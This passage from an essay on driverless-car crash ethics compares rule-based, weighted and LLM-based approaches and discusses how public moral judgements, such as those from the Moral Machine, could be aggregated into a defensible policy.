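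GenEth's driving cases concern when a car should take over from a human driver. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a drunk driver is drifting between lanes. Taking over improves harm prevention by 2 points and reduces respect for the driver's wishes by 2, and the ethicist approves. In another case, the driver steers safely round an obstacle. Taking over would again reduce respect by 2 points but would prevent no harm, and the ethicist disapproves. The software could infer that the car should take over if this improves harm prevention by at least 2 points, even if it reduces respect by 2.

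In GenEth, a person supplies the list of duties, the scores and the verdicts. The Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched the software's about 88% of the time. This is good evidence that GenEth can extend a pattern of judgement to new cases. GenEth helps much less with the choice between B and C, because it needs cases on which ethicists agree, and they would probably not agree on this one.

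### Ranking the rules

In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues described the "rulebooks" they used on driverless cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible manoeuvre by how badly it breaks that rule, and designers rank the rules by priority. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a rule with higher priority.

A rulebook might have one rule against endangering people outside the car and another against endangering the passenger. If the first rule takes priority, the rulebook selects B, because the combined risk to the pedestrian and the cyclist is 0.10 under B, 0.16 under C and 0.30 under A. If the passenger comes first, it selects A, because her risk is 0.01 under A and 0.02 under C. Compared with C, choosing A would save one passenger in every hundred such crashes but cause 13 more deaths overall.

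Designers may also leave two rules unranked, which is sensible when they have no good reason to put either first. But then this rulebook cannot rank any two of the three manoeuvres, because each does better than the other on one rule. It can be used to choose a manoeuvre only after someone ranks the rules or adds another.

### Weighing the risks

Weights avoid the harshness of a strict ranking. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) set out a simple weighting method. For each path the car could take, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability, and adds up the results. Goodall thinks the hardest technical problem is estimating the probabilities and the hardest moral problem is assigning the severities. The table of three manoeuvres avoids the moral problem only by counting every death as 1 and ignoring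 injuries.

A car that used insurance costs, an obvious measure of severity, would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. Accurate statistics raise another problem. According to figures that Goodall quotes, a driver of 70 is three times as likely to die in a given collision as a driver of 20, and a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. Software that used these figures to minimise expected deaths would tend to steer into young men, even if none of its rules mentioned age or sex. So someone also has to decide which facts the car may use.

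Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a more elaborate planner in 2023 and tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to everyone nearby. It compares the paths by a weighted sum that takes account of the total risk, how equally the risk falls on different people, how badly the worst-off person fares, and who is responsible for the danger. The planner also limits the risk that the car may accept.

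A version with only two terms shows how the weights affect the car's choice. Let *w* be the weight on expected deaths and 1 − *w* the weight on the largest individual risk. If *w* is 0.2, B scores 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.140 and C scores 0.148, so the car hits the barrier. If *w* is 0.5, B scores 0.170 and C scores 0.160, so the car turns towards the cyclist. The choice changes when *w* passes one third. A person still has to choose *w*, even though the planner can calculate that threshold.

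### Conflicting rules and uncertain perception

Goodall applies the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to cars to show how quickly simple rules go wrong. The first law forbids a robot to injure anyone or, through inaction, to let anyone come to harm. A car that followed this law literally might not brake hard, because its passengers could get whiplash, and might not even leave the driveway. Designers could add exceptions, but new roads and freak accidents would keep creating conflicts. Goodall recommends that the car "brake and evade" when its rules conflict or do not cover a situation. That is sensible if there is somewhere safe to go. But in the crash with three manoeuvres, A brakes while B and C evade, so this instruction would not determine which to choose.

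Rules conflict in ordinary driving too. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented 18 experts with a scenario in which a car comes up behind a slow cyclist. The car can't legally cross the solid double yellow lines, but the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger will be on time for an important meeting if the car keeps its speed. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law. Suryana and colleagues propose that a car may depart from a rule, within limits, if following it strictly would undermine something important. Most human drivers would probably accept this, but a programmer would have to know how important something must be before the car may break the law for it.

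A rule can also give the wrong answer if the car has inaccurate facts. If the cyclist's real risk under C were 0.19 instead of 0.14, C would cause 0.23 expected deaths, and a rule that minimises deaths should select B. No car can estimate a stranger's chance of dying to within a few percentage points in half a second. Engineers can reduce such errors with better sensors and crash data, so this limit is technical.

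Doubt about whether someone is there also raises a moral question. Suppose the software is only 50% sure that the shape in the cycle lane is a cyclist, so it halves her risk to 0.07. Expected deaths under C fall to 0.11 and the largest individual risk falls to 0.07, so the rule that minimises deaths and the rule that minimises the largest risk now both lead to C. A cyclist whom the sensors detect poorly, perhaps because her bicycle has no lights, would get less protection than one they detect well. Discounting her risk in this way is correct for estimating expected deaths, but she could reasonably object to bearing more risk because the company bought a cheap camera.

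### Whether morality can be written down

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that nobody can capture human moral judgement in a list of rules, so more rules or data would not solve the problem. They think moral judgement takes abilities that robots cannot have, such as moral imagination or seeing certain facts as morally important. They add that even a robot that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

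Their subject was autonomous weapons, and the point about reasons matters less for cars. A pedestrian mostly wants the car to miss her and cares less about why it does. The point about rules is more serious, and the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended a similar view, called particularism. He argues that a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Similarly, a pedestrian's crossing on red might count as accepting some extra risk, but it seems irrelevant if she is three years old or running from an attacker. A designer can add exceptions for children and for people fleeing danger, but Dancy would expect those exceptions to have exceptions.

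Dancy's examples show that short rules will sometimes be wrong, but they don't show that every rule must be. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, point out that a principle can make the importance of one fact depend on others. Under a rule that minimises expected deaths, for example, a cyclist's presence is a reason not to swerve if she is in the way, but not if a wall protects her.

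If Dancy is right, any crash policy will be wrong in some cases that nobody foresaw, whether an engineer, a professor or a referendum chooses it, because it has to be set before the crash. Human judgement in the car would not solve this problem, because nobody there has time to use it.

### Why a rough rule may be good enough

A rule can be wrong in some cases and still work better than letting people judge each case. A limit of 30 miles an hour is too low for an empty street at dawn, but drivers who set their own limits would often misjudge the street, sometimes in their own favour. William Grove and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2000 when they reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions, mostly about health and behaviour, with those of formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. This suggests that people who depart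 from a rule because a case seems special are often mistaken. The comparison with crashes is imperfect, because one can later check whether a patient recovered but not whether a crash policy gave the morally correct verdict.

A public rule also lets people plan. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to particularism partly because people who followed no principles would be unpredictable and therefore hard to trust. If cyclists know that cars never swerve into an occupied cycle lane, they can ride there with some confidence. "Stay in lane and brake" has this advantage, but it kills 13 more people than C in every hundred crashes like the one in the table. Whether it is the best rule overall depends on how common such crashes are and how many collisions predictability prevents.

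This is a good reply to the claim that morality is too complicated for rules. It supports using fixed rules in cars, but not choosing them by logic alone, because several rough rules are available and they protect different people. It also makes a public decision easier, since lay people can understand and debate a rule such as "never swerve into an occupied cycle lane" more readily than a numerical weight of one third.

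### Whether language models are the emotionless reasoners

Purves and his colleagues were writing about machines that follow lists of rules. A language model instead learns patterns from enormous amounts of human writing, so nobody has to write moral rules for it. That may help with Dancy's problem, but a language model is an odd choice for someone who distrusts ordinary people's feelings, because it learned from what those people wrote.

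In *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 seems to have absorbed human feelings about driverless crashes from its training text. Chu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a report of a pedestrian's death caused by either a human driver or an automated driving system. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4's average blame rating was 9.01 for the automated system and its manufacturer, and 8.30 for the human driver. Chinese participants in an earlier study had given 7.92 and 7.42. GPT-4 also reported stronger negative feelings about the automated system's crash, as people had, though it may simply have reproduced how people write about such crashes. GPT-3.5 treated the two drivers alike in this study. Both models date from 2023, and Chu and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to hold machines to a higher standard. But an impartial reasoner would need such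 a reason instead of just absorbing the attitude from people.

Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52. Many models' choices favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people's did, but often more strongly. GPT-4's preference for larger groups was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for humans, and its preference for pedestrians over passengers was 0.5, compared with 0.1 for humans.

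Updates could reverse a model's preference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers by 0.7, which means they spared the passengers in about 85% of the relevant dilemmas. A later version favoured pedestrians by the same margin. If a carmaker had relied on this model for its crash policy, a routine update would have shifted most of the danger from pedestrians to passengers without anyone deciding that this was fairer.

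Some of these apparent preferences may come from how the questions were set up. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the scenarios in Takemoto's first study were unbalanced, so that a model which always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour larger groups, old people and men. The later Moral Machine studies describe their method as following Takemoto's, so their figures may have the same fault. Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and then made trivial changes to the question, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They tested four models on 16 versions of each question. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, gave the same answer to all 16 versions for only 12.61% of the questions. It was most consistent in saving humans over pets and in saving more lives, and least consistent in choosing between men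 and women.

Newer models may be more reliable. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten of the scenarios appeared in two wordings, and each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of them. Although this test is much easier than Oh and Demberg's, the result is encouraging.

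Madur also compared the models' answers with and without explicit reasoning. If logic could settle moral questions, one might expect models that reason well to reach the same verdicts. They agreed on most scenarios in both conditions, but agreement was close to chance on the 21 scenarios where their verdicts without reasoning were not unanimous. Reasoning brought the models somewhat closer together on those 21, but the evidence for this is weak. Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so chance alone could explain some of the change. All five models changed the ethical theory they cited more often than they changed their verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, changed its verdict in 1% of scenarios and its theory in 9%. It looks as if the models were fitting a principle to a verdict they already had, which is what Greene suspects philosophers of doing.

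A bias towards inaction would be a particular problem in a crash. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas, none of them about driving. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version he waits for your instruction, and in the second he will go ahead unless you stop him. A model that advises doing nothing both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. Models did this in anywhere from 6% of pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B). Gemini 2.0 Flash more often made the opposite error, advising intervention both times in 23% of pairs. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to expose the bias, and larger models in the same family showed less of it. But if a model behaved this way when asked about a crash, its verdict could depend on whether the programmer had described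 swerving or staying in lane as the car's default.

Part of this bias probably comes from companies' training choices. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training companies use to shape a model's answers, and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely source of the preference for inaction. A company could try to train the bias away, but *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that someone would first have to decide which biases a model should keep, which is an ethical choice. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, for example, would want to keep some preference for inaction.

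People can also give a model its values deliberately. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o to pursue its own interests and another to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions' answers supported saving more lives in a crash. When family members were in the car, the self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers, while the other version's answers did not change. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes driving software that engineers can train on either a utilitarian or a Kantian basis. Engineers chose the values for each version, even if it applies them consistently.

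Larger models come closer to human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations and measured how far each was from the Moral Machine's visitors across the nine preferences. Making a model ten times larger reduced the distance by about 21%, so halving the distance would require making it roughly a thousand times larger. Models that reasoned before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. But closeness to people is a strange measure of moral quality for anyone who thinks people judge badly, since a model could improve its score by learning to spare executives before homeless people.

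### How often the choice of rule matters

A supporter of logic alone could win the argument by deriving a verdict on the three manoeuvres from facts and logic, without any moral premise. Philosophers have long attempted such derivations, but none is generally accepted. A more promising defence, which engineers could test, is that the moral premise hardly ever matters because nearly all reasonable rules would lead to the same manoeuvre.

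Engineers could reconstruct many thousands of recorded driverless-car crashes and near misses in a simulator and work out what the car would do under different rules. These might include minimising expected deaths, minimising the largest individual risk, putting passengers first, and braking in lane. People would still have to choose between the rules if they disagreed in one case in a million, but the choice would matter little and engineers could reasonably work on brakes instead. The choice would affect a great many people if the rules disagreed in one case in fifty. The test should include ordinary manoeuvres such as overtaking, where the rules may well disagree more often, though with much less at stake each time. The engineers should also vary the estimated risks within the sensors' margin of error. If this changed what the car would do more often than changing the rule did, better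 sensors would do more good than a better crash policy.

A similar test would help assess Dancy's objection. Several people could study the reconstructed crashes at leisure, without knowing what any rule recommended, and write down what the car should have done. Where they agreed with one another but not with the rule, they would have found an exception that programmers could try to add. If they kept finding such exceptions however many the programmers added, Dancy would have a strong case against relying on rules. If they mostly disagreed with one another, their judgement of individual cases would be a poor substitute for a rule. Researchers could give a language model the same test, describing each crash in many ways, to see whether its verdicts depended on the crash or on the description.

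## Whether public judgements can be turned into a defensible policy

Even if lay people judge crashes about as well as experts do, someone still has to turn millions of answers into one policy. People's answers change with how the question is asked, and two methods of counting the same answers can give different results. A defensible policy would have to hold up under reasonable changes to the question and the counting method, and respect the rights of people who are outvoted.

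### Objections to the Moral Machine's questions

In *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* (2019), the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that the Moral Machine's questions are the wrong ones and are framed so that people are bound to decide badly. One of her objections is that visitors to the site judge a single outcome, while a programmer sets a policy. A visitor who spares an executive and lets a homeless man die may think little of it, since somebody had to die. If every car in the country did the same, homeless people would be less safe on every street, and they would know that the cars' policy was the reason.

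An article in The Conversation explains why the certain outcomes in the Moral Machine's scenarios, which van Wynsberghe also criticised, are a problem for policymakers. Suppose a car must impose either a 10% risk of death on a child or a 50% risk on a pensioner. If a child's death counts *k* times as much as a pensioner's, the expected harms are 0.1*k* and 0.5, so the car should endanger the pensioner only if *k* is more than 5. The Moral Machine's visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time, but *k* can't be calculated from that figure. If everyone thought children mattered slightly more, everyone would spare the child even though *k* was close to 1.

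The British philosopher John Harris objects on legal grounds in *The Immoral Machine* (Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics, 2020). He accuses the experiment's makers of assuming that a car may kill innocent road users when necessary. An English court rejected that principle in 1884, when it convicted shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy to survive. Harris also compares voting on moral questions to finding out whether the Earth is flat by asking what people would prefer.

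Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, answer that legislators can change the law within the limits of constitutional rights, and may consider public preferences when they do. They add that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas a regulator writes a rule for crashes that will keep happening. This answers the legal objection reasonably well. Harris is right that a majority can be wrong, but the comparison with the shape of the Earth is poor when the question is how much risk people will accept in return for safer streets, because their attitudes affect which risks are reasonable to impose on them.

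Nagler and Helbing, in a comment on the experiment, object that favouring children or athletes abandons the principle of equality behind many constitutions. They want cars to choose at random so that everyone has the same weight. A regulator who wants impartiality would still have to decide whether to give each manoeuvre the same chance or each person the same risk. In the earlier crash with three manoeuvres (A: brake in lane, B: hit the barrier, C: swerve towards the cyclist), a car that chose each a third of the time would give the pedestrian a 14% risk of death and the other two people about 5% each. To equalise the risks, it would have to choose A about 3% of the time and B and C about 48% each. Everyone would then face a risk of just under 7%, and about 20 people would die in every hundred such crashes, compared with 18 if the car always chose C. Some people would accept two more deaths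 for the sake of equality and others would not.

A more general objection is that some preferences should never become policy, however many people share them. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that in other studies many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. The Moral Machine left out race, but if it had been included, no majority could have justified programming cars to follow the result. Savulescu and his co-authors still think the public's views should count, because moral theories give conflicting advice about crashes and philosophers base those theories partly on their own intuitions. They think that if theorists alone decided, "the tyranny of the unusual few" would replace the tyranny of the majority.

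The Moral Machine's designers accept much of this, since they never wanted a poll to settle policy. But Jean-François Bonnefon, whom Paulo and colleagues quote, finds it unfortunate that Germany's citizens had no chance to state their preferences when the specialists disagreed. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) defend such experiments as early warning, because governments can most easily steer a technology before it spreads, when they know least about how people will react to it. This is a fair defence of collecting answers. However, some of the same designers also helped to build a system that computes verdicts from those answers, so the critics were attacking a real proposal.

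### Letting people refuse to choose between lives

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore someone's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program driverless cars. Some participants had to choose between, for example, killing children to save elderly people and killing elderly people to save children. Others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

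That option does not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question.

| Choice | Answer when people had to choose | Chose "treat equally" | Chose the reworded option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
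| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More or fewer lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Nearly nine in ten people who had to choose saved women, yet almost nobody wanted a car to favour either sex when they could reject the choice. The results also bear on Jaques's objection, because participants who had to choose were asked about programming cars, not about a single crash, and still gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors. Asking about a policy therefore made less difference than allowing people to reject the choice. But participants did not read about what living with each policy would be like, and doing so might have changed their answers further.

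The Moral Machine's designers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They suggest that the third option would look much worse if it said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions when the wording changed. Some of that fall may have occurred because the two studies recruited people from different online panels.

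They also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after judging 13 crashes. It had nine sliders, one for each preference, and visitors could move any of them to the middle to show that the feature should not matter. Each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices. More than 99% of the visitors who saw the page moved at least one slider, which left data from 585,531 people. The most common final position was the middle for sex, fitness, social status, swerving, and pedestrians against passengers, but not for species, number of lives, age or obeying the law. Social status was the only preference for which the sliders clearly contradicted the earlier choices.

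Paulo and colleagues suspect that some visitors left their sliders near the starting point to seem consistent. They also point out that "equality" could mean either that the car ignores personal features and stays in its lane or that it chooses at random. They doubt that many people want random choice, because it would often kill the larger group, and only 0.3% of participants in the first study wanted to save fewer people. This inference is weak, because someone can want a random choice that gives everyone the same chance without wanting more people to die.

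Under both methods, most people do not want cars to consider sex, fitness or status, and most want cars to save more lives when the option to treat everyone equally mentions killing. The methods give different results on age. A legislator could reasonably rely on the first two findings but should treat the public's view on children and pensioners as unknown.

### Changing people's point of view

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tried to make people's judgements more impartial in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019). They ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants in total. One experiment was about a driverless car that could swerve to save nine pedestrians, but would kill its passenger by doing so. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people, which would give them a 90% risk of dying if the car stayed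 on course and a 10% risk if it swerved. These participants were more willing than the others to support a policy of swerving.

The exercise is a sensible way to stop people from thinking only as passengers, but it isn't neutral between moral theories. It follows Harsanyi in assuming that each person has an equal chance of being anyone in the crash, which favours saving the greatest number. Rawls's focus on the worst position would not favour the larger group in this way, because someone dies whichever choice is made.

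People's point of view also matters for manufacturers' less dramatic choices about a car's perception. Chan and colleagues asked the public how bad it would be for a car to mistake one thing for another, such as a human for a piece of road, and received 5,045 proposals between June 2019 and November 2020. People who answered as passengers differed significantly from people who answered as other road users, and men differed from women. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software would detect pedestrians dangerously close to the car. The researchers do not recommend programming cars with these answers, and a regulator who wanted to would first have to decide whose point of view to use.

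Virtual reality is a more vivid way to put people in a crash. In a 2012 study, Carlos David Navarrete and colleagues placed 147 people in a simulated version of the switch case, and 133 of them (90.5%) diverted the boxcar to kill one person instead of five. In a 2017 study by Leon Sütfeld and colleagues, 105 people drove a virtual car and had either four seconds or one second to decide which of two obstacles to hit. The obstacles included people and animals. Drivers with only one second chose less consistently.

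Savulescu and colleagues mention evidence that people are more willing to sacrifice some to save others in virtual reality simulations than in questionnaires, and suggest that researchers could use this evidence to correct survey data. That correction would be right if a regulator wanted to predict what drivers do, but a split-second choice is a poor guide to which rule a driver would support. Virtual reality would be more useful if people could experience the same crash from the positions of the passenger, the pedestrian and the cyclist before discussing the policy together.

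### From pairs of crashes to a verdict

The Moral Machine team and computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University have shown how software could turn individual answers into a decision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, use four steps:

1. People compare pairs of crashes. The system used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, or about 14 each.
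2. The software fits a model of each voter. It gives every feature of a crash a weight, and adds up the weights to score any crash, including ones that the voter never saw.
3. It averages the voters' models into a single model.
4. When a car faces a new dilemma, it scores the available options with the average model and picks the highest.

The last step applies only when the car has no safe option and the law does not dictate what it should do. A legislature could therefore forbid the use of certain features before votes had any effect.

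The fitted models allow for people's inconsistency. If one option scores *d* points higher than another, the model predicts that the voter will prefer it with probability Φ(*d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 0.8 a 79% chance, and a gap of 2 a 98% chance. The software infers the weights from the voter's choices.

An invented example with three voters shows what the averaging does. A car can stay on course and kill two people, or swerve and kill one. Each voter assigns a weight to each death and a weight to swerving.

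| Voter | Each death | Swerving | Score for staying | Score for swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −1.0 | −0.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Jonas | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Kim | −0.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Average | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

Ines and Jonas prefer swerving, but under the average model the car stays on course because Kim's preference is so strong. Strength here means consistency, so someone who refuses to swerve in every comparison gets a large weight for swerving, while someone who hesitates between two considerations gets smaller weights. The method therefore gives more influence to people with one fixed idea than to people who find the choice difficult. It also doesn't solve the problem of the child and the pensioner, since a voter's consistency does not measure how much more one death matters than another. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar criticism of a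 study on kidney donation. They write that if people prefer a young patient with probability 0.9, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

Their main mathematical result concerns the choice of voting rule. Two well-known rules, plurality, which picks the option with the most first places, and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, often produce different winners. The theorem shows that in the average model both would accept the option with the highest score, as would any other rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Engineers therefore don't have to choose between the usual rules. But the theorem applies to the votes that the average model predicts, not to those that Ines, Jonas and Kim would cast, and two of those three would vote against the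 car's choice.

The system still has one advantage over asking a single expert, because it may cancel out individual mistakes, such as a click on the wrong picture or an unusual view about cats, though not a prejudice that most voters share.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method and adds two conditions for using it. People should gain nothing by lying about their preferences or by voting more than once. An open website meets neither condition. A carmaker's fans could answer repeatedly and always choose to protect passengers, which would move the average towards the company's interests.

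### Training a car on human feedback

A more recent approach lets people reward the software directly. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), two students with no training in ethics were shown pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one from each pair. The researchers used these choices to train software to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right in a crash. They used 200 invented crashes and kept 40 of them for testing. They then compared the software's decisions with those of a rule that minimises casualties.

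With the students' feedback, the software followed the rule in only 42.5% of the test cases, compared with a peak of 90.3% without the feedback. In about half of the crashes, the version with feedback sacrificed the car's occupants when the rule did not require it, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to reward heroism.

This is very thin evidence about human morality. Two people cannot represent the public, and a peak score is not strictly comparable with a final test score. The software also swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the crashes. There is no obvious moral reason to prefer right to left, so at least part of the failure was probably technical.

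In the experiment, the researchers counted every departure from their rule as an error, but a supporter of public consultation might regard some of those departures as the public's considered choice. A regulator that asks the public for feedback but also fixes the right answer in advance has to say which prevails when the two conflict.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Averaging can override a majority, so it might seem better just to count votes. That can fail too, even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank the three manoeuvres as follows:

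| Voter | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | A, B, C | Never endanger the uninvolved cyclist, and otherwise stay in lane |
| Marc | B, C, A | Keep the largest risk to any one person as low as possible |
| Nora | C, A, B | Never drive the passenger into a barrier, and otherwise minimise deaths |

Lena and Nora prefer manoeuvre A to B, Lena and Marc prefer B to C, and Marc and Nora prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever manoeuvre the car makes, two of the three people would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

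Such a cycle gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the three voters first choose between A and B, and then between the winner and C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins. If they start with A and C, B wins, even though everyone votes honestly and keeps the same preferences throughout.

Experts are just as vulnerable to this cycle. Lena could be a lawyer, Marc a philosopher and Nora an engineer, and their reasons would be no more or less respectable than before. The cycle is therefore no reason to take the decision away from the public and give it to a committee. Noothigattu's system avoids cycles because its average model gives each option a single score, but this means ignoring the pattern of disagreement that produces them.

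Cycles are also fairly unusual. If three people ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Governments can avoid the problem if they ask about a single number and everyone prefers numbers closer to their own ideal. Suppose five citizens must decide how heavily a car should weigh a pedestrian's death compared with a passenger's, and their ideal answers are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The middle answer, 2, would beat any other number in a one-on-one majority vote. The middle answer is also hard to manipulate. If the last citizen said 100 instead of 10, the average would jump from 3.4 to 21.4, but the middle answer would still be 2.

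This is a good reason to ask the public for a weight rather than a verdict on each crash. Asking for a weight works only if people disagree about that one number. Lena's objection to endangering the cyclist can't be expressed as a weight, so a society that shared her concern would need a separate vote on whether cars may steer towards people who are not already in danger.

### Screening out prejudice

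The simplest filter prevents a car from acting on certain preferences. Engineers could apply it to Noothigattu's system by setting the weights for sex and social status to zero, however the public had voted. Evidence suggests that most people would support such a limit, although critics of consultation sometimes assume that experts would have to impose it on prejudiced voters. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

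People can therefore have a bias and still vote to keep it out of their cars. But the study's question covered all the personal features together, so the result doesn't settle what to do about age. A ban on considering age would overrule the 39% in the second study who wanted to save the young even when they could choose the reworded option. Some of them may have had a better reason than prejudice.

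### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues propose a more ambitious filter, a collective version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Rawls's method, which the Andersons borrowed for their software, is to adjust judgements and principles until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public, and the result is a policy.

Researchers first discard answers that depend on the wording or order of the questions or on the respondent's mood. They also check that people understood the question and had time to think, and make sure the sample represents the population. Policymakers, advised by ethicists, lawyers and other specialists, then compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for making it policy. Policymakers drop a preference that most reasonable theories reject,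 even if it is popular.

Three of the Moral Machine's preferences differ in how much support they get from moral theories. The preference for saving women has none from utilitarians, Kantians or contractualists (who ask what people would agree to from a fair starting point), because they see no reason to favour either sex. Utilitarians support saving more lives, and so would contractualists who didn't know which person they would be, but a strict Kantian may refuse to trade one person's rights for the good of others. Utilitarians also tend to favour the young, who have more life ahead of them, while the German commission's Kantian rule forbids any distinction by age.

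The method handles clear prejudice well, and it gives people who dislike the outcome a reason they can examine. It helps much less when some theories support a popular preference and others reject it, and its inventors admit that they have no ready procedure for such cases. They suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. This may be sensible, but it makes the method depend partly on the opinions it is supposed to test.

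They also accept the Moral Machine's data too readily at the first stage. They consider it robust because answers hardly varied between demographic groups, or between people who saw pictures and people who read descriptions. But Bigman and Gray had already shown that support for saving children drops from 96% to 22% when people can choose to treat everyone equally. Even if the question's wording exaggerated that drop, a preference that changes so much is not yet a considered judgement.

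### Citizens' panels

A panel gives people the time and information that an online survey does not. Savulescu and his co-authors would hold citizens' juries before the experts deliberate, so the experts have to work with values the public has already discussed. In 2018 and 2019, the British government sponsored workshops on driverless vehicles with about 150 members of the public. The workshops covered topics such as safety, access, jobs and accountability, and are little help in deciding whom a car should put at risk.

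Polls of electricity customers in Texas give clearer evidence that deliberation changes minds. Between 1996 and 1998, power companies there used a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. They polled random samples of customers, gave them balanced briefings, brought them together for a weekend of discussion with experts, and polled them again. The average share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

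A change of that size shows that first answers can be a poor guide to what people think after discussion, but not that the later answers were better. Participants may have learned something important about power stations, or they may have worked out what the organisers hoped to hear. The same doubt would apply to a panel on crash policy, particularly if a carmaker wrote the briefing. A panel of a hundred people also has no more right than a committee to bind everyone else unless an elected body or a referendum gives it that right.

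### Who chooses the filter

Every method of filtering public judgements moves some power from the people who give them to the people who design the filter. In collective reflective equilibrium, whoever lists the moral theories has considerable influence. Utilitarians and contractualists favour saving the greater number and Kantians do not, so the count is two to one. If the list also includes strict egalitarians, who would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, the count is tied. No fact about cars determines how many theories belong on the list, or whether two versions of utilitarianism count as one theory or two.

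If ethicists choose the list of moral theories used to filter public judgements, the public's influence depends on the experts whose authority is in dispute. If a majority chooses it, they could leave out a theory that protects minorities. A random panel could choose instead, but whoever briefs the panel could influence its choice. Changing the filter doesn't escape this regress, because someone has to choose the new filter too.

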